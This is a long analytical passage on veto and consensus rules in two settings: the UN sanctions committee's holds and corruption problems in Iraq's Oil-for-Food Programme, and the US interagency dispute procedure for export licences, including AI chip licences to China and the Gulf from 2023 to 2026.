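In the week before 11 May, the committee released 24 contracts worth $42 million and placed another 24, worth $238 million, on hold. The number of held contracts stayed the same, but their value rose by $196 million. One electricity contract accounted for $147 million of the new holds, but the others still averaged about $4 million each, compared with less than $2 million for the released contracts. At $42 million a week, the committee would have needed about 88 weeks to clear the $3.7 billion on hold, even with no new holds. One week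 is a small sample, but it shows why a count of contracts could make the committee look as if it was keeping up.

The new holds that week included diesel locomotives, water pumps, generators and laboratory equipment. Sevan argued that such holds did damage disproportionate to their number because other supplies depended on the held goods. "You can't distribute supplies if you don't have trucks," he told Reuters. He also said Iraq was irreparably damaging some of its oil wells by pumping without needed spare parts. Since oil sales paid for the whole programme, a hold on spare parts could eventually reduce the money for food.

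The calculation that shows how members' objections add up also applies to contracts, and it supports his point about trucks. A hold rate of 10% can delay much more than 10% of the work. If a water project needs five contracts and each has an independent 10% chance of being held, all five avoid a hold in only 59% of cases. At the oil industry's hold rate of 21%, the figure drops to 31%. The real effect may be smaller, since holds can cluster on the same projects and a project can sometimes start without one of its parts.

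Volcker and colleagues concluded that Sevan had secretly asked for and received Iraqi oil allocations for a small trading company, and had made nearly $150,000 from them. This gave him a reason to stay on good terms with Iraq. His argument about trucks may still be right, but his account of how much harm the holds did needs support from other sources. He also said that Iraq had to choose its contractors more carefully, so he did not blame the committee for every delay.

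### Surcharges: when consensus protected corruption

The United States also complained about the consensus rule, because other members could use it to block efforts against corruption. Problems began with the oil overseers, experts who advised the committee on prices and checked oil contracts. The rules required at least four, but by June 1998 two had resigned. The United States and China disagreed about who should replace them, and the committee could not appoint anyone unless both agreed. After another resignation, one overseer, a Russian, served alone from mid-1999 until August 2000.

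Each oil contract needed approval from two overseers, so for that year every contract had to go to the full committee. The Security Council ended the dispute by letting the Secretary-General choose the new overseers, and members agreed that they should not come from a permanent member. He appointed a Dutch expert and a Danish expert. This tie-break had been available throughout the dispute, but nobody had used it for more than two years.

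Iraq started demanding secret payments from oil buyers in late 2000. The scheme relied on the UN's official price, which the committee usually approved a month in advance. If the market price was higher, a buyer could resell the oil at a profit and pay part of that profit to Iraq outside the UN account. From December 2000 to July 2001, Iraq asked for 19 reductions in the official price and three increases.

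The overseers told the committee what was happening. They thought a normal profit for these buyers was about 5 cents a barrel, or $75,000 on an average cargo, but in late September 2001 the margin was about 40 cents, or $600,000 a cargo. Many buyers were small companies with little more than a telephone and a fax machine.

In March 2001 the United States proposed allowing only buyers with experience and good credit to register. France, China and Russia objected. Russia, whose companies were the largest buyers of Iraqi oil, said there was no evidence of surcharges. France later said it could support the spirit of the proposal, but only as part of a broader review that included the contracts on hold, which made the American holds a bargaining point in a separate dispute about corruption.

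Britain then tried to shorten the pricing period so that the official price would stay closer to the market. The committee could not agree on this either, and the chairman took the dispute to the Security Council in September 2001. Russia was not ready to decide, so the Council did not resolve it either. The French representative suggested replacing consensus with majority voting in the committee, but nobody took up the idea.

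In October 2001, the United States and Britain began withholding approval of each month's oil price until the month was over, when they could compare the price with what the oil had actually been worth. They needed no one else's agreement to do this, and oil sales continued in the meantime. This "retroactive pricing" left buyers with less profit from which to pay Iraq. Russia and China protested, but they could not approve a price without American and British consent.

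A member can therefore use a veto to change policy as well as to block change. If a body has to renew an approval every month, a member can withhold its consent until the others accept a new policy. This would not have helped with registering buyers, because every member had to approve that reform.

Oil exports fell after the change. Russia and China blamed the uncertainty about prices, while the United States and Britain blamed Iraq for continuing to demand surcharges. Later events fit the American and British explanation better. Iraq gave up the surcharges in September 2002, and exports rose over the following months even though retroactive pricing stayed in place until 2003. But while Iraq refused to give way, the policy meant lower exports and so less money for civilian goods.

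At a congressional hearing published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The United Nations Oil-for-Food Program* (2005), the Republican chairman, Ed Whitfield, said that countries whose companies profited from Iraq's schemes had used the consensus rule to stop reform. If he was right, those countries had captured the committee. Russia's behaviour fits the accusation, but Russia also opposed the sanctions in general, so it might have resisted reform even without the oil contracts.

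Bart Stupak, the senior Democrat at the hearing, pointed out that American refineries were the largest buyers of Iraqi crude in early 2002, often through intermediaries. He also said that other members of the sanctions committee had refused to send Syria a letter about its oil pipeline from Iraq because the United States would not discuss illegal trade by its allies Jordan and Turkey. The consensus rule could thus protect each side's allies, since members could block action against one country's smuggling unless the committee also addressed another's.

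### Kickbacks: the holds nobody placed

Iraq also took money from the contracts for civilian goods. It had suppliers raise their prices, often by about 10%, and pay the difference back as a fee for "after-sales service" or transport inside Iraq. The UN account paid the inflated price, and Iraq received cash it could spend on anything.

In March 2001 the United States proposed warning all suppliers that such payments were illegal. France and Russia said they were waiting for instructions from their governments, and the committee never adopted the proposal. Russia maintained that there was no proof of the payments, and the committee could not agree to look for evidence. A US official told the inquiry that "we cancelled each other out" and that the result was the status quo.

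The consensus rule explains why the committee did not investigate or issue a warning, but not why members let suspicious contracts through, since any member could have placed a hold alone. In 2001 and 2002, OIP sent the committee at least 70 reports saying that a contract's price looked too high. Volcker and colleagues found that members had held only one of these contracts because of its price, and that Iraq had demanded kickbacks on at least 45 of the 70.

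The United States held 33 of these contracts but gave price as a reason for only one. An American official said that overpriced contracts usually raised other concerns, such as dual use, and that reviewers emphasised those instead. Price may therefore have influenced more holds than the records show. In 1999 a US diplomat also told reporters that Washington was holding contracts with companies that paid Iraqi officials.

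Still, many of the suspicious contracts went ahead. Fourteen of the fifteen that Britain warned OIP about in its April 2001 letter were eventually approved. Suppliers delivered on eleven, and Iraqi records show demands for kickbacks on ten of those.

OIP and the governments on the committee each expected the other to act on high prices. OIP believed it could report a high price but not reject a contract because of it. Only 11 of the 70 reports explained the problem in any detail. One supplier justified its price partly by "Better negotiation with the client", and OIP passed this on without comment. Several governments said they had relied on OIP to check prices, but they never asked it for a more thorough review.

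Britain told the inquiry that other members were already attacking it for its dual-use holds, and that it could not politically sustain holds based only on price without OIP's support. Each hold used up some goodwill, so the United States and Britain seem to have reserved holds for goods that might be used in weapons. That priority was reasonable, but as Volcker and colleagues pointed out, Iraq could have spent the kickbacks on smuggled weapons more dangerous than the goods on hold.

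After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Defense Department auditors examined 759 contracts that the UN had already approved and funded. They found possible overpricing of $656 million in contracts worth $3.1 billion. They found it in 87% of food contracts, compared with 37% of the others. Kickbacks were easier to hide in food contracts because reviewers looking for weapons had little reason to study them.

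### The reverse veto

The permanent members disagreed about when the sanctions themselves should end. Resolution 687, adopted in April 1991, set conditions for lifting them but no date. Because all five permanent members had to accept that Iraq had met the conditions, any one of them could keep the sanctions in force after the others wanted to remove them. Graham-Brown (1995), in *Security Council Conflicts Over Sanctions*, uses Ian Johnstone's term "reverse veto" for this power, to distinguish it from a permanent member's ordinary veto over imposing sanctions.

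The conditions were open to different readings. Under one paragraph, the ban on buying Iraqi oil would end once Iraq had met the requirements on its weapons and on a compensation fund. Under another, the Council would review the ban on selling goods to Iraq in light of the government's policies, including its compliance with "all relevant resolutions". By early 1995 France, Russia and China thought Iraq was close to meeting the terms for oil. The United States and Britain insisted that no sanctions be lifted until Iraq had complied with every relevant resolution, which they took to include one on the Iraqi government's treatment of its own people.

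Commercial interests could explain the French and Russian position, since both countries were discussing new oil fields with Iraq, which also owed Russia large debts. But the American conditions were hard for Iraq to meet. According to Graham-Brown, US officials believed that the Iraqi government could not stay in power if it stopped repressing its people. On that view, Iraq's leaders would have had to give up power to get the sanctions lifted, so they had little reason to cooperate.

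Unlike the sanctions, the Oil-for-Food Programme would expire unless the Security Council renewed it, which it did about every six months through thirteen phases. If the members had failed to agree, the relief would have run out while the sanctions continued. An end date for the sanctions would have put the pressure on the governments that wanted to keep them, because they would have needed a new vote. There was no end date, and the Council lifted the economic sanctions only on 22 May 2003, after the invasion had removed Saddam Hussein's government.

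### Nine votes for compensation

Another UN body dealing with Iraq, the UN Compensation Commission, used 25% to 30% of Iraq's oil money to pay people, companies and governments for losses caused by the invasion of Kuwait. Its governing council had the same fifteen member countries as the Security Council, but it could take most decisions with nine votes, and the permanent members had no veto. A single government therefore couldn't block a payment that nine members supported, whereas on the sanctions committee it could stop Iraq from buying a generator with its oil money.

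This doesn't prove that majority voting would have worked as well for the 661 Committee, because mistakenly approving laboratory equipment might help a weapons programme, while a mistaken compensation payment wastes money. The United States would probably not have accepted the Oil-for-Food Programme if nine other governments could have overruled it on dual-use goods. Russia would have lost its power to stop the surcharge reforms if nine members had supported them. Both sides would have given up something, so it is unsurprising that the French proposal for majority voting failed.

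### Two lists that changed the default

The Security Council kept members' vetoes but reduced the number of contracts they could hold. In December 1999, Resolution 1284 created a "green list" of goods with no foreseeable military use, such as food and medicine. The UN's Office of the Iraq Programme could approve contracts for these goods by itself and only had to notify the committee. Members still had to agree on what went on the list, but they could not hold contracts for goods already on it.

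Most contracts still went to the committee, and the value of contracts on hold kept rising, from $1.7 billion in August 2000 to $3.7 billion nine months later. The green list covered the goods that caused the fewest disputes. Generators and locomotives were not on it, so any member could still block contracts for them.

In May 2002, Resolution 1409 reversed the green-list rule, under which a product needed the committee's approval unless members had agreed that it was harmless. The resolution created the Goods Review List, which named items that members had agreed in advance might have a military use. The UN weapons inspectors and the International Atomic Energy Agency checked the goods in each contract against this list. OIP then sent contracts for listed items to the committee and could approve everything else itself.

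The resolution also directed OIP to reconsider many existing holds under the new rules. One of the contracts on hold was for fogging machines, which spray insecticide or other liquids as a fine mist. It had been among the fifteen in Britain's letter of April 2001, and the United States and Britain had each placed a hold on it. OIP approved it in November 2002 because fogging machines were not on the new list. An OIP official recalled that many other contracts came off hold in the same way.

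After the change, OIP was responsible for almost all contracts. Members could still ask for copies of approved contracts, but they could not reverse an approval. They could only object in principle and try to prevent similar contracts in future. One US official said Washington had welcomed both lists because they let it concentrate on the goods that worried it most. The members were still as divided over Iraq, but they now argued about each type of product once, when they wrote the list, instead of each time somebody wanted to sell it.

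The lists did not address kickbacks. OIP approved at least 28 of the 70 contracts with suspicious prices on its own authority, because the goods were harmless. After the reform, members could no longer hold those contracts, though they had hardly ever used holds to challenge a price. OIP still believed it could not reject a contract for being too expensive, so nobody was clearly responsible for stopping overpriced contracts.

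### North Korea and the general exemption for aid

The Security Council's committee on North Korea also works by consensus. It can exempt aid organisations case by case, for instance to let them import machinery or metal equipment that the sanctions ban. As with the contracts for Iraq, one member's objection can delay equipment that every other member considers harmless.

In December 2022 the Council adopted a more general solution for UN asset freezes, which forbid making funds or resources available to listed people and organisations. Under Resolution 2664, providing the money, goods and services needed for humanitarian aid does not violate these freezes. Aid groups covered by the resolution do not have to apply to a sanctions committee first, so members have no application to hold. The exemption applies only to asset freezes, so an organisation that wants to bring banned machinery into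 North Korea still needs the committee's approval.

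## How US agencies decide export licences together

Under the US procedure for licensing dual-use exports, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each object to a sale that BIS wants to approve but, unlike the members of CoCom and the 661 Committee, none has a veto. An objection sends the case to a higher level, where the other members can outvote the objector.

President Bill Clinton set out the procedure in Executive Order 12981, published in the Federal Register as *Administration of Export Controls* (1995). BIS's regulations repeat it with small changes. The 90-day limit on decisions comes from the order and the regulations rather than a statute, though BIS and its critics both call it statutory. Congress endorsed the order's procedures in the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* (2018) only as a "sense of Congress", an opinion that does not bind the agencies. Another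 such opinion in the U.S. Code is that licences should generally take 30 days. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so an applicant cannot use it to sue over a late decision.

### Before a dispute: the first 39 days

BIS's nine-day check and the departments' 30-day review make up the first 39 days. Defense looks mainly at military uses, Energy at nuclear ones, and State at foreign policy, terrorism and human rights. Specialist groups chaired by State can discuss missile, nuclear, chemical and biological cases before the departments make their recommendations.

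A department can also tell BIS that it doesn't need to see certain types of application. Like the green list for Iraq, this takes harmless goods out of the joint review, but each department gives up only its own review and doesn't need the others to agree.

The rules limit some of the pauses in the 90-day clock. If officials want to check a foreign buyer before approving a sale, they must request the check within five days of deciding they need it, and finish analysing the result within five days. Otherwise the time counts towards the 90 days. But the rules don't limit how long the check itself takes, or how long a foreign government takes to give assurances about the goods.

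Checks on buyers can explain few of the delays. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* counts only 54 checks before licensing, in a year when BIS handled roughly 30,000 applications. Questions to the applicant probably pause the clock more often. Clinton's order lets a department ask for more information after reading the applicant's first reply, and the clock stops again while the applicant answers. The ten-day window for pointing out gaps therefore protects applicants from repeated questions less than it first appears to.

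### Three committees and the President

If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, where civil servants from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State discuss it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA can send non-voting representatives. The applicant can present information in person at an open session. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the chair, who considers the departments' recommendations but does not have to follow the majority.

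Under the regulations, the chair has 14 days to decide. According to BIS's web page *Operating Committee (OC)*, decisions come within 14 days "on average", which suggests that some take longer.

A department that disagrees with the chair has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. Its members are officials at about the level of assistant secretary, and they have 11 days to decide by majority vote. A dissenting department then has five days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, which consists of the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. The Board also has 11 days to decide by majority vote. Any department that loses there has five days to appeal to the President, who has no deadline.

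Appealing gets harder at each level. The first and second appeals must both cite a legal basis. An official in a Senate-confirmed post, or someone acting in that post, must sign the first. The head of the department must sign the second and the letter appealing to the President. A department is unlikely to appeal routine cases all the way to the President, because its head would have to spend time and goodwill on each one.

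The Advisory Committee has four voting departments, so it can split two against two. Neither the order nor the regulations cover a tie. In practice, the Operating Committee chair's decision stands, as Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired that committee from 2015 to June 2021, explained in *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*, an article republished by her law firm, Bass, Berry & Sims.

This tie-break gives Commerce an advantage. Suppose the chair approves a sale, Defense appeals, and Commerce's representative supports the chair. Defense needs the votes of both State and Energy to overturn the approval, while Commerce needs only one of them to keep it.

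### One disputed application, day by day

Suppose an American company applies to sell a precision machine tool to an aircraft-parts factory in India, and BIS registers the application on 2 March 2026. Defense recommends denial because the factory might also make missile parts, while the other departments support the sale with conditions. The Operating Committee chair approves the sale. Defense then appeals at every level and loses each vote three to one.

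The table's figures apply when every official uses all the time allowed. The last column adds 65 days of pauses during the departments' review: 25 while the company answers a question from Defense and 40 for a check on the factory.

| Step | Days allowed | Day on the clock | Date without pauses | Date with 65 days of pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS registers the application | – | 0 | 2 March | 2 March |
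| BIS refers it to the departments | 9 | 9 | 11 March | 11 March |
| Departments make recommendations | 30 | 39 | 10 April | 14 June |
| Operating Committee chair decides | 14 | 53 | 24 April | 28 June |
| Defense appeals | 5 | 58 | 29 April | 3 July |
| Advisory Committee votes | 11 | 69 | 10 May | 14 July |
| Secretary of Defense appeals | 5 | 74 | 15 May | 19 July |
| Review Board votes | 11 | 85 | 26 May | 30 July |
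| Secretary of Defense appeals to the President | 5 | 90 | 31 May | 4 August |

The steps add up to exactly 90 days, so every appeal fits within the limit only if no decision is late. By 4 August the company has waited 155 days, but BIS can still report that it met the limit. The President then has to decide, which could take any length of time.

Defense had no veto in this example, but its objection added 51 days, 14 for the chair's decision and 37 for the appeals. An exporter can lose a sale over a delay that long if the buyer has another supplier.

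The appeals process provides no similar remedy when BIS delays. If BIS doesn't decide, the departments have no decision to appeal, and the company cannot start an appeal itself. The order lets a department head ask the Secretary of Commerce to refer a licensing matter to the Review Board, but the Board then only makes recommendations to the Secretary. BIS must resolve a case or refer it to the President within 90 days, but no mechanism enforces the referral. In February 2025, for instance, licensing officers put some applications in a "hold" status during a policy review, according to an industry group quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025).

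### GAO's 2025 review

From February 2024 to June 2025, GAO audited how BIS works with the other departments. The auditors interviewed officials from all four departments and compared the departments' procedures with federal standards for sharing information. They also analysed BIS's budget, staffing and workload.

BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, but the part of BIS that reviews licences grew only from 217 positions to 218. Most of the new posts went to enforcement and to a new office for the security of communications technology. The number of applications that BIS processed rose by 53%, from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023. Applications per position therefore rose from about 114 to 174, though some of those staff write rules rather than review licences. BIS had not made a long-term staffing plan for the whole bureau since 2016.

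Departments often could not easily see the information they needed. BIS handles applications in an unclassified system, while the other departments review them in a classified one. BIS keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified website that few outside reviewers can open. Energy officials told GAO they did not always know a report existed.

GAO found through interviews that some officials had recommended denial to start the dispute procedure, which gave them access to more information. This is a slow way to get information, but a department that lacks it has little reason to stay silent, because silence counts as consent. Some recorded disputes may therefore involve no disagreement about the sale. GAO did not count how often officials recommended denial for this reason.

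GAO also looked at licence conditions, such as a ban on passing the technology to another company. Defense said BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases. It said that in three of these the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made, and in two they covered goods or uses that were not part of the sale. BIS said it had eventually imposed conditions on the other two licences.

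BIS cited a 2014 memorandum about standard licence wording to justify removing conditions from licences. Defense replied that the memorandum did not allow BIS to remove conditions without consulting the department that had proposed them. Defense had learned of the removals only when its reviewers searched old licences for precedents.

Defense chose the seven licences, so they can't show how common the practice was, and BIS may have been right that the five sets of conditions were unnecessary. But a reluctant department often accepts a sale because of the conditions attached to it. If BIS can remove them afterwards, that department has more reason to insist on denial. BIS said it had agreed in 2023 to send such disagreements up for discussion instead, but GAO pointed out that the seven cases had already been through the Operating Committee.

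GAO recommended that Commerce:

- make a long-term staffing plan for BIS
- give the other departments access to all relevant information on each application
- consult them before changing conditions they had recommended
- agree written guidance on conditions with them.

Commerce accepted all four recommendations, but in December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond to them further. GAO still lists all four as open.

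### Processing times and the number of disputes

BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025 and took 62 days on average. In fiscal year 2023 it processed nearly 38,000, approved 85% of them, and took 38 days on average, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

Critics use these two years to argue that the current administration has slowed licensing. A letter to BIS published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) makes this comparison and adds that Commerce has lost about 20% of its staff. BIS instead compares 2025 with calendar year 2024, when the average was already 60 days. If that figure is right, most of the increase came before the administration changed in January 2025. BIS also blames a 43-day government shutdown for slowing reviews in late 2025.

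The 90-day limit applies to each application, so many could have exceeded it even though BIS presents its 62-day average as well within the limit. The average also seems to cover only the applications that BIS finished. If so, an application pending for a year doesn't raise the average until BIS decides it, and a large backlog can make the system look faster than it is.

Applications involving China took an average of about 77 days in fiscal year 2022, compared with about 40 for all applications, according to written testimony by the head of BIS reported by Reuters. The government approved 69.9% of the China applications.

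Traditionally, few applications have led to a formal dispute. Kim estimated in 2021 that about 1% reached the Operating Committee and that departments appealed 5% to 10% of its decisions to the Advisory Committee. Cases rarely reached the Review Board. In a year with 38,000 applications, these rates would mean about 380 cases for the Operating Committee and 19 to 38 for the Advisory Committee.

The share has probably risen since then. A BIS official said in January 2024 that more disagreements with other agencies were delaying chip licences, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Fixing Chip Licensing Delays, Not Approving 'Many' Huawei Applications, Official Says* (2024). BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2022* and *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* had a section on disputed applications. The 2025 report has none, so outsiders can't use it to check whether disputes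 increased as processing slowed.

Formal disputes are still unlikely to explain most of the slowdown. The average processing time rose by 22 days between fiscal 2023 and calendar 2024. If every dispute went through all the appeals and added the full 51 days, about 43% of all applications would have had to be disputed to cause this increase. Even if each dispute added a year, the share of applications disputed, traditionally 1%, would have had to rise by about six percentage points.

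### Does the chair have too much power?

Some members of Congress think Commerce, which also promotes American business, has too much control over disputed cases. Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for Win-At-All-Costs Approach to Preventing PRC Access* describes a House committee report that recommended majority voting in the Operating Committee, especially for exports to China. Over fiscal years 2017 to 2019, the report said, the number of decisions the Operating Committee made without consensus rose 60%.

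More disagreement does not show that the chair decided those cases badly. Kim attributes much of the committee's extra work to new rules. In 2019 and 2020, BIS began to require licences for ordinary technology sold to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC, but its rules did not make clear which sales to approve.

Kim defends the chair as a neutral civil servant who applies the rules to the facts, much as a judge would. She argues that a department that dislikes a policy should try to change the regulation instead of fighting individual applications. She says the chair went against Defense only when Defense's recommendation lacked factual support or did not meet the legal standard for denial. She also says the "vast majority" of the chair's decisions followed unanimous recommendations. Since only disputed cases reach the committee, the departments presumably often came to agree during the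 discussion. Kim was defending her own record, and her claims are hard to check because the committee's deliberations are confidential.

She was responding to a 2021 proposal in Congress, which did not pass and which, as she describes it, would have let any one department's view dominate. At the traditional dispute rate, refusing every disputed application would have lowered the overall approval rate by no more than one percentage point. But departments would probably object more often if each objection were final, and exporters would have to offer them more to avoid an objection.

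Majority voting would be a smaller change, and the Operating Committee already uses it for some goods. Clinton introduced it for commercial satellites and certain jet-engine technology in *Amendment to Executive Order 12981* (1996). These goods were moving from the stricter list of military exports to Commerce's list, so the vote may have reassured departments worried about losing control. Kim says a 2018 law extended voting to cases involving "emerging and foundational" technologies.

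Majority voting among the four departments would matter mainly when three oppose a sale that the chair would otherwise approve. If three support a sale and Defense opposes it, a neutral chair would probably approve it anyway. If they split two against two, somebody still has to break the tie.

Those three departments can already win by appealing to the Advisory Committee if their representatives there vote the same way. Majority voting would save them up to 16 days and the need to get a senior official to sign an appeal. Commerce would have to appeal instead, which could matter if political appointees are reluctant to challenge another department.

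Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS can better minimize risk of unauthorized releases to China, report says* describes an inspector general's review of 76 of the 17,801 licences for China approved between October 2017 and September 2022. None of the 76 broke the export regulations. If they were a random sample, the share of improper approvals among all 17,801 could still be as high as 3.9%, or nearly 700 licences. The review also tested only whether approvals followed the rules, and many critics think the rules themselves are too permissive.

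The policy set by political leaders may matter more than the voting rule. BIS says that the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations it considers a security risk. In the last nine months of 2025, BIS granted 16, a fall from about 44 a month to fewer than two under the same committee procedure. BIS published these figures to criticise the previous administration and did not say how many applications each administration had received, so the figures do not show approval rates. Still, the Operating Committee's voting rule cannot explain such a large difference.

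Others worry that Defense, Energy and State have too many ways to stall. They can ask repeated questions, recommend denial in order to see a file, and appeal cases they expect to lose. But recent complaints from exporters are mostly about Commerce. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), only 30% of respondents thought Commerce's BIS followed its procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 47% for the other agencies.

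A survey of 31 exporters in CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* had similar results. Several respondents said that applications for China seemed to be stuck at the final approval stage while staff waited for guidance from BIS's leaders. Both surveys reflect the views of companies that want faster licences, and exporters can't see most of what happens inside the government. If the exporters are right about where applications are stuck, majority voting in the Operating Committee would do little to release them, because the delay begins after the other departments have finished their reviews.

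## AI chip export licences, 2023 to 2026

After October 2023, the US departments reviewing export licences disagreed about so many AI chip applications that their disputes overwhelmed the Operating Committee. From 2025, exporters complained mainly about BIS itself, where Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler reportedly claimed the power to stop almost any licence, whatever the departments had recommended.

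### Disputes over the October 2023 rules

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In October 2023 BIS issued complex new rules on those chips and the tools that make them. Export Compliance Daily reported that Eileen Albanese, who ran the BIS office for national security controls, said the other departments needed time to digest the rules and disagreed with BIS about licences for both the chips and the tools. She said the Operating Committee was "never designed to handle a large quantity of cases in dispute".

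At the usual dispute rate of about 1%, the committee received seven or eight cases a week. Even if the rate had only doubled, the same few officials would have had about fifteen cases a week, each with a 14-day deadline.

Albanese did not describe individual disputes. As a remedy, BIS wanted all the agencies to be "working from the same set of requirements", which suggests that they were reading the rules differently. They might have disagreed, for instance, about how much an exporter had to prove about its buyer. Once the agencies agree on such a point, they can apply the answer to every similar application, much as happened with the Goods Review List for Iraq. Shared requirements help less when the agencies want different policies, because they will then disagree about the requirements too.

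In January 2024 Albanese said that BIS had dealt with most of these problems and that exporters would see faster decisions. BIS's overall average processing time was much longer in 2024 than in fiscal year 2023, but it covers everything from firearms to supercomputers, so chip cases could have sped up without changing it much.

She also said that BIS had approved few recent applications to supply Huawei because the administration was still reviewing its policy. Those exporters were waiting for a political decision, so a shared interpretation of the October rules would not have helped them.

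### Near paralysis in 2025

Soon after the Trump administration took office in January 2025, licensing officers were told to suspend all processing. The pause was still in force in March, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Transport Topics. Bloomberg relied on a person familiar with the matter and on photographs of an officer's written procedures. Kessler, a trade lawyer, became Under Secretary in March 2025. Some staff groaned when he told them in February 2026 that there was no pause and that the bureau's statistics showed no change.

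By 1 August 2025, thousands of export licence applications were waiting. Two sources told Reuters that turmoil had left the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) nearly paralysed (*US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals*, Maritime Professional, 2025). One US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. The delays extended well beyond chips for China, as a trade consultant described them also affecting sensors, radars and sonar going to Latin America. BIS was still approving some licences, especially for allied countries.

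Reuters' sources also said Kessler had urged staff to limit contact with companies, and staff had trouble getting his office's permission to attend meetings with other agencies. If so, the departments had fewer chances to settle disagreements informally.

The backlog delayed licences for Nvidia's H20, a weaker AI chip made for the Chinese market. On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that sales could go ahead. Although this settled the policy, Nvidia still needed a licence for each sale. About two weeks after the announcement, BIS had not issued any, and billions of dollars of orders were waiting.

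### The H200, from announcement to shipment

The more powerful H200 took much longer to reach China. The table combines dates from the Financial Express article *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, congressional records and later news reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell H200s to approved Chinese customers |
| 19 December 2025 | Nvidia applies to export H200s to Tencent |
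| 15 January 2026 | BIS's rule on case-by-case review appears in the Federal Register |
| By 11 May 2026 | BIS has approved 21 applications for H200s and AMD's similar MI325X |
| 14 July 2026 | Kessler tells Congress that there have been "minimal exports" of H200s to China |
| By 21 August 2026 | H200s are entering China under Beijing's own import licences |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the licensed chips to China |

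The Tencent date comes from J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated news report on documents that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published. If BIS had approved that application by 11 May, approval took at most 143 days. Even 143 days would not prove that BIS missed its 90-day limit, because pauses don't count toward the limit. Nvidia says the whole process took more than half a year, which presumably also includes time before the application or approvals after May.

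Under the January rule, reviewers had to check that sales to China did not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, that buyers screened their own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips. Chips that entered the United States on their way to China also faced a 25% tariff.

American approval did not guarantee delivery. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, BIS marked the approved licences "Approved, not shipped" in its May records, and Reuters reported that month that about ten companies had clearance but had received no chips. Kessler's July testimony, reported in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), was the first official statement that shipments had begun.

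By then Beijing was the main obstacle. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that Chinese companies had to keep outside the mainland most of the chips that the United States let them buy. About 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each.

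In April, Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall* concluded that BIS delays appeared to explain why Nvidia had sold no H200s to China. Later records show that the delays were only part of the explanation. The sales needed approval from both the US and Chinese governments, and faster decisions by BIS would have left more chips waiting for Chinese approval.

Nvidia eventually sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. It stopped these sales three weeks later and gave no public reason.

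Companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, or about 26%, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The share varied widely between buyers. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that Alibaba got permission for 75,000 of about 950,000 chips, while Tencent got all 150,000 it sought. The Tencent figure is hard to reconcile with the December application, which J News Network says was for 445,000 H200s for Tencent alone. Nvidia may have reduced or replaced that application. Because companies can change their requests and some applications were probably still pending, the 26% is a poor guide to how often BIS refused.

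### The Gulf and the missing global rule

In 2025 BIS let Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chip company, export to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on condition of dollar-for-dollar investment in the United States. Tom's Hardware points out that officials had to negotiate each case separately. Nazak Nikakhtar, who ran BIS during Trump's first term, praised these confidential agreements as stricter than the national limits on chips that the Biden administration had planned.

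In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that BIS had given G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, access to advanced chips without a licence. She also noted that Emirati officials and entities had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the Trump family's cryptocurrency businesses. In November a new rule required licences for the Emirates, except for transactions involving only preapproved entities.

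No settled global policy guided these decisions. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Commerce said in May 2025 that it would replace the rule, and later withdrew a draft replacement. According to Holland & Knight, Commerce said it would not enforce the old rule but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. In the eighteen months between the May announcement and the rescission, exporters had no reliable guide to what would follow.

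### One official's review of nearly every licence

Several people told Bloomberg that since 2025 Kessler had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. He reportedly has an IT system that speeds up these checks and lets him block any application. His predecessors rarely took part in individual cases, and the regulations give the Under Secretary a defined role only in appeals. Lutnick, his superior, reportedly demanded the final word on many decisions too.

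A person familiar with the bureau's operations called the account of Lutnick's involvement false and said that tighter control had not caused a backlog. A White House spokesman defended the bureau's "hands-on approach" and said that it no longer rubber-stamped serious decisions. Neither denied that Kessler reviews individual licences.

He cannot study every application. At the 2025 rate of roughly 120 each working day, spending five minutes on each would take ten hours a day. He must therefore skim most files, pick out a few to study, or let them pile up.

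The delay depends on what BIS does with the cases Kessler never opens. They go ahead on time if BIS issues a licence unless he stops it, but they are all on hold if BIS waits for his approval. Bloomberg's sources described a power to block, which fits either arrangement, but exporters' complaints about applications stuck at the final stage fit the second one better.

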